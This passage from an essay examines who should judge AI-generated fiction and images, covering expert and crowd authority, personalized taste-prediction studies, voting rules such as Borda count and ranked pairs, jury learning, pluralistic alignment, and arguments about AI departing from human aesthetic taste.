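The Prix Pascal, which three French technology entrepreneurs launched in October 2026, avoids the problem by requiring AI. It is for unpublished fiction in French co-written with AI, and had no jury or declared prize money at launch, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026). The founders call it the first prize of its kind, though a contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already accepted human, machine and hybrid stories in 2024. They also say that "only the work itself matters", but entrants must submit their prompts and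 describe their process, Dancey-Downs reports, so the jury will know more about how each book was made than most literary juries do.

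## Who should have the final say, and by what procedure?

Writers who enter a prize agree to let its jury decide, and those who dislike its rules can stay out. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story has made no such agreement with the people whose choices trained it, and she usually can't find out who they were. If Estlund is right that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority over others, those people would need some justification beyond good judgment for deciding what she reads.

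### What entitles a judge?

A judge might claim the right to decide on any of four grounds. The judge may be competent, or may be one of the people the decision affects. The people subject to the decision may have consented to it, or may be able to challenge it by finding out how it was made and getting it changed.

Experts have the best claim to competence, but they are seldom the people who will read a chatbot's stories, and those readers didn't choose them. Once a company trains a reward model on a critic's choices, readers can't argue with her as they could if she had published her judgments in signed reviews.

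A crowd's claim to the final say depends on whether the decision affects its members. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone an AI system will affect. Since nobody can ask all of these people, the paper suggests drawing a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives. People could also pass their vote to someone they trust. Delegation suits taste because a reader could give her vote to a critic she admires, and the critic's expertise would then carry weight with the reader's consent.

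Markets do best on consent because each buyer decides for herself, but they lose this advantage when a company uses one person's choices to train the model everyone uses.

Developers control the model, and somebody has to answer for what it does. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue that designers bear some responsibility for a technology because it makes some outcomes more likely for its users and others less likely. They recommend consulting the people it will significantly affect. On this view, a company can't excuse a bland model by saying that its raters liked bland stories, because it chose the raters. But this responsibility is a duty to choose judges carefully, and it gives the developers' own taste no extra weight.

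The user has the strongest claim to judge the story she asked for. She is most affected by it, she can reject a draft by asking for another, and nobody knows better whether she enjoyed it. This suggests that a company should stop looking for one judge and let each user judge the work she requests.

### Predicting one person's taste

A user can't read every draft a model might write, so somebody or something has to guess which one she would choose. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested whether software can do this better than people in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. Thirty participants in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A chatbot then asked each of them 35 questions in Japanese about the subjects they liked, the pictures that gave them goosebumps and their tastes in general.

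A language model used the interviews and most of the ratings to describe features that might explain a person's taste, and a second language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph. The final system combined these scores with the prediction of an ordinary image model trained on the same person's ratings. On 45 photographs the system hadn't trained on, its predictions differed from the person's ratings by an average of 0.549 points.

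Human predictors, who were other participants shown the same ratings and summaries of the same interviews, did worst of all the methods compared. For 22 of the 30 people, the system beat the best of five human predictors. The humans' mistakes leaned towards their own ratings of the photographs. This is a good reason to be wary of raters who choose on users' behalf, since they may report their own taste even when they try not to.

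However, the interviews added very little. The full system's average error was only 2.3% smaller than the ordinary image model's 0.561 points, and both beat the best human predictor for the same number of people. Removing the interviews raised the full system's average error by only 0.003 points, to 0.552. Abe and colleagues still say the interviews played a crucial role, because the system had no statistically clear advantage without them. The interviews may matter more for favourites, since the full system's error was 21% smaller than the image model's on the 59 occasions when someone gave a photograph the top rating.

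The system also came closer to people's original ratings than their own second ratings of the same photographs did, more than two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than her future self can. But changes in mood could also explain the result. Suppose each rating is a settled opinion plus a passing mood, which shifts it by 0.4 points on average. A system that knew only the settled opinion would miss the original rating by 0.4 on average. A second rating includes a second mood, so the two ratings would differ by about 0.57 on average if moods follow a bell curve (0.4 × √2). The system could therefore beat the second rating even if it knew the person's settled taste somewhat less well than she does.

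Choices between pictures can replace the interview. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, scored each picture on 50 visual dimensions and used each user's past choices to estimate how much they cared about each dimension. In a test on 631 users of a public image-comparison site, the method predicted about 77% of choices it hadn't seen, 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than a version that weighted the dimensions the same way for everyone.

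They then used the personal scores to steer an image generator. GPT-5.5 picked the steered pictures over the unsteered ones in 63% of comparisons, using a profile it had drawn up from each user's choices. The users never saw the pictures, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed.

Individual taste in fiction has been studied less. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict individual experts' yes-or-no verdicts on the originality and flexibility of 48 stories. The best version agreed with the experts moderately well (a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for ordinary training). But the method uses a signal calculated from the expert's written explanation of the verdict, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the model had those explanations during the test, which would have given it something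 close to the answer.

### Readers who change

A personal judge learns from what someone used to like. A reader who has always chosen warm endings will keep getting them, and may never find out that she could enjoy the story with the training dummy. Levinson would see this as a loss. Riggle's Oliver, who has good reasons to stay with Proust and Radiohead, might be content. Abe and colleagues themselves worry that modelling people's taste could oversimplify it and keep it from changing.

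People also sometimes want things they wouldn't choose themselves. A subscriber to a literary magazine pays an editor partly to send her stories she wouldn't have picked. A company could allow for this by occasionally including an unfamiliar draft and asking the reader about it a week later, instead of counting only her first click. This is acceptable only if she can turn the surprises off. The company's profile of her taste only predicts what she would choose, so she also needs a way to correct or delete it. Bai and colleagues warn that such profiles may reveal sensitive information.

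Personal judges still need a shared default, and somebody has to decide which population sets it. In the method of Bai and colleagues, a user's weight on each dimension is the population's weight plus her personal deviation from it. Suppose the population's weight on film grain is −0.5, and one user's deviation, estimated from her choices, is +1.2. Her weight is then 0.7, so the generator gives her grainy pictures. A new user has no recorded choices, so she gets the population's −0.5.

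Some works also have to serve many people at once. A town that commissions a mural can't paint a different one for each resident. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that most technical work on alignment is about one person with one AI system, which leaves open how to align a system with many people who disagree.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

In an influential paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, they couldn't expect to convince everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value that evidence alone won't reconcile. Building it in anyway would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore asks which principles people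 could fairly agree on despite their moral disagreements.

He discusses three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons, as many religions and philosophies accept human rights. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. The third is to combine people's views through a fair voting rule.

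The argument applies partly to taste. Disagreement about the widower's story is at least as reasonable as disagreement about morality, and a company that had identified Hume's true judges would have just as much trouble convincing everyone else. But the stakes are lower, because a user who gets a story she dislikes loses a few minutes, which is hardly domination. The case for fairness is stronger when a default affects what a whole public gets to read or which traditions an image model can draw.

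People are unlikely to reach an overlapping consensus on which stories are good, but they might reach one on procedure. For example, they might agree that a model should follow an explicit request for a style. Gabriel warns that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires. "Follow the request" is more specific than "write well", so agreement on it should hide less disagreement.

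The veil of ignorance gives a clearer result. Suppose you didn't know whether you would prefer lush or spare prose, only that 75% of people prefer spare. You would probably accept spare prose as the default, since it is more likely to suit you. You would also insist on an easy way to get lush prose, in case you were in the minority. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would want opportunities for human control because they value their own freedom. An easy way to change the default is a small example of such control.

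Developers already use written principles in constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced. People write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to criticise and compare outputs, which replaces many human ratings. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who contributes to the list. The researchers who wrote an early list admitted that they had chosen its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". For creative work, a written list is easier to challenge than a reward model because users can read it. But a model applying a rule against clichés must still decide which phrases are clichés, so much of the taste would still come from the model.

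*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role rather than anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. This approach works well where a role already has standards. A copy editor is supposed to serve the author's intentions even when the editor's own taste differs, and an AI writing assistant could follow the same rule. A storyteller's role gives less guidance, because good storytellers share no common rule about endings.

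### One set of readers, three winners

If people vote on a default, the voting rule can matter as much as the voters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the options are the widower's story, the dummy story and a comic version, and the readers rank them like this:

| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Widower | Dummy | Comic |
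| 4 | Widower | Comic | Dummy |
| 9 | Dummy | Comic | Widower |
| 4 | Comic | Widower | Dummy |
| 2 | Comic | Dummy | Widower |

Under a Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, the comic story wins with 25 points, ahead of the dummy story with 24 and the widower's story with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the comic story because it has the fewest first places, and the widower's story then beats the dummy story by 12 votes to 11.

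A voting rule called ranked pairs compares the stories two at a time. A majority prefers the widower's story to the dummy story, the dummy story to the comic one, and the comic one to the widower's. The rule breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 for the widower's story over the dummy story, so the dummy story comes first.

A better rule would not remove the problem entirely. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The rule must handle any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the last condition, which makes it important who chooses the options.

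This affects AI feedback because a model often writes several drafts that hardly differ. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer the dummy story to the widower's. Someone then adds a copy of the widower's story with a clumsier opening, which everyone ranks just below the original. Under Borda count, which ordinary preference learning implicitly uses, the original widower's story now gets 140 points and the dummy story 120, so adding the copy makes the widower's story win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes further conditions under which alignment methods provably break rules that a fair vote should satisfy.

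A good rule for combining ratings can also make exaggeration pointless. If three raters honestly give a draft 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5. The rater who dislikes it can pull the average down to 4 by reporting a 0. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6 however low she rates the draft. But it would also stay at 6 if she truly hated the draft, so a company that uses the median loses some information about how strongly raters feel.

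Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether experienced evaluators should get more votes than others, which elections normally forbid. In matters of taste, extra votes would be easiest to defend if users had agreed to them and could see how many the experts had. A company could avoid some of these choices by offering several models, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to a dinner party splitting up to go to two restaurants. They worry that multiple AI systems might divide people or come into conflict, but that risk seems small for short stories.

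### Changing one seat on a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes developers choose openly whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. A developer specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by saying what kind of person should fill each seat. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median jury's result.

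Suppose a company uses such a jury to choose a default version of the neighbour story, and some seats go to readers of literary magazines and the rest to readers of popular fiction. Their predicted scores, out of 4, are:

| | Dummy story | Widower's story |
|---|---|---|
| Literary readers | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Popular-fiction readers | 1.8 | 2.6 |

With four literary readers and eight popular-fiction readers, the widower's story beats the dummy story by an average of 2.40 to 2.27. If one more seat goes to a literary reader, the dummy story wins by 2.38 to 2.35, even though no reader has changed her mind about either story.

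One seat decides the verdict because averaging the scores gives weight to how strongly jurors feel, and the literary readers feel more strongly. If each juror voted for her favourite instead, the literary readers would need seven seats to win. So the company would have to defend both who sits on the jury and how their scores are combined.

Gordon and colleagues can search automatically for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This would give users something specific to challenge. A user who disliked the default jury's verdict could learn that replacing one juror would reverse it, and argue that a reader like her should have that seat.

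They also tested the method on offensive comments, where disagreement is common too. Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries that were much more diverse than the original pool of raters. These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, and the reversals tended to be on the comments that divided raters most. The study can't show that the new verdicts were better, since there was no independent standard to compare them with.

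The same experiment suggests that assigning jury seats by demographic group would represent taste only crudely. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the groups they belonged to lowered the error to 0.81, and learning about each rater individually lowered it to 0.61. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual. If taste works similarly, a company should choose jurors by what they have liked before, not by age or gender alone. Gordon and colleagues mention such a use, in which an amateur designer picks a jury that reflects a particular artistic school.

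The jurors are also only predictions, so they don't discuss the story or change one another's minds by pointing out details, which is a large part of how people judge art. The method also doesn't settle who designs the jury. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try different ones.

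### More than one answer

A company could also avoid picking a single winner. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect different values. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

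Matching the split in a population's preferences can give more readers a story they like less than sending everyone the most popular one would. Suppose again that 75% of readers prefer the dummy story and 25% the widower's. If the company sends everyone the dummy story, 25% get the draft they like less. If it sends each reader a story at random in those proportions, 37.5% do (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75). Random variety keeps the less popular style in circulation, where people can discover it, but a company that wants to please each reader would do better to ask her which she prefers.

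Showing both drafts would let every reader pick her own favourite. This is easy with pictures, which people can compare at a glance, but few people want to read two novels to choose one. Somebody also has to decide which drafts are reasonable enough to show. Steering is more practical for long work. If users don't know what to ask for, a model could describe two or three possible treatments in a sentence each before it starts writing.

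Steering also requires someone to decide which perspectives a model should be able to represent. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. A user who asks for "a Nigerian story" might get a stereotype that few Nigerian writers would recognise, and she won't notice if she has never read Nigerian fiction.

### Workshops with a Persian Gulf art world

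People who know a tradition well are more likely to notice problems in AI work that draws on it. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024), Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues used Becker's idea of an art world to design a different kind of evaluation. They brought together three artists and three commentators (an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator), all with expertise in the art of the Persian Gulf region.

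The group met for a workshop, and the artists then spent several weeks making work about their own identities with whatever image generators they liked. They kept logs and could consult the commentators. In a second workshop, everyone discussed the results and how the artists had made them.

One artist tried to put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into generated images of carpets and ceramics. She liked how naturally the lettering fitted the patterns, but the text was gibberish. It reminded the curator of nineteenth-century orientalist painters, who filled in the writing on carpets with squiggles. A rater who couldn't read the script would probably have seen only an attractive carpet. Image models often garbled lettering at the time, but the commentators could explain why this mattered more here than on a shop sign.

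Participants in the discussions also disagreed about what developers should do. Another artist had combined models based on Instagram photographs, historical photographs of women and traditional Iranian paintings, because each source left something out. This led to a proposal for a shared library of images that anyone could correct, like Wikipedia. The art historian doubted that AI should learn everything about Iran, saying "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". She and a third artist preferred archives that a community could keep partly closed. A developer who asked the art world whether to collect more Iranian pictures would therefore have got conflicting but well-argued answers.

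Six people can't represent a region, and the researchers recruited them through their own professional networks. The commentators worked at American universities and British museums. Some participants co-authored the paper, which gave them credit for their work but makes the paper a less independent account of how well the method worked. The study also didn't compare the participants' judgments with those of ordinary raters.

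The participants had a good claim to competence, and the treatment of their traditions affected them directly. But nobody in the Gulf had chosen them, and they could only advise. The workshops are best seen as a way to find faults that a vote would miss. To give such a group real authority, a company would have to let it delay or change a release, and let other artists from the region have a say in who joins.

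### Art that departs from taste

All these procedures try to make AI follow somebody's taste more faithfully. Helliwell (2024) questions that aim in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*. Discussions of alignment usually concern moral values, but she argues that the problem as normally framed also covers aesthetic values, and that we don't want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values. According to AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, her idea is that future AI might create aesthetic value by challenging human tastes instead of mimicking them.

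A model that only produces what people already like will probably miss the next change in taste. The history of art gives this some support. A model trained on the Salon jury's verdicts would have learned to avoid Impressionism, and one trained on jazz critics' judgments from the early 1930s would have learned to avoid the electric guitar.

The best reply is that people still have to decide which departures from current taste are worth anything. Most are just bad, and audiences came to love the electric guitar because they heard something in it. If no human ever came to enjoy a machine's strange new music, it is hard to see what value it would have or who would benefit from it. On this view, valuable new music fits a taste that people don't yet have but could acquire, so they still make the final judgment, but at a later date.

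Helliwell could accept most of this and still have a point about training. A reward model is fitted to present taste, so it can't identify a departure from that taste that people will value in ten years. If a company discards every low-scoring draft, later audiences can't discover any of them. This is a good argument for keeping models able to produce work that scores badly today.

Helliwell's argument is a poor reason to send unusual work to people who didn't ask for it. Guo and colleagues cite Helliwell in their case against universal aesthetic alignment, but they also object to models that override the user, and a model that answered every request with challenging work would do that too. Someone who wants a verse for a birthday card should get one. Unusual work could appear in a separate mode that users choose, or in a magazine or gallery whose editor or curator has decided to take the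 risk. People have usually found difficult art in similar ways, by looking for it themselves or by trusting someone who had.
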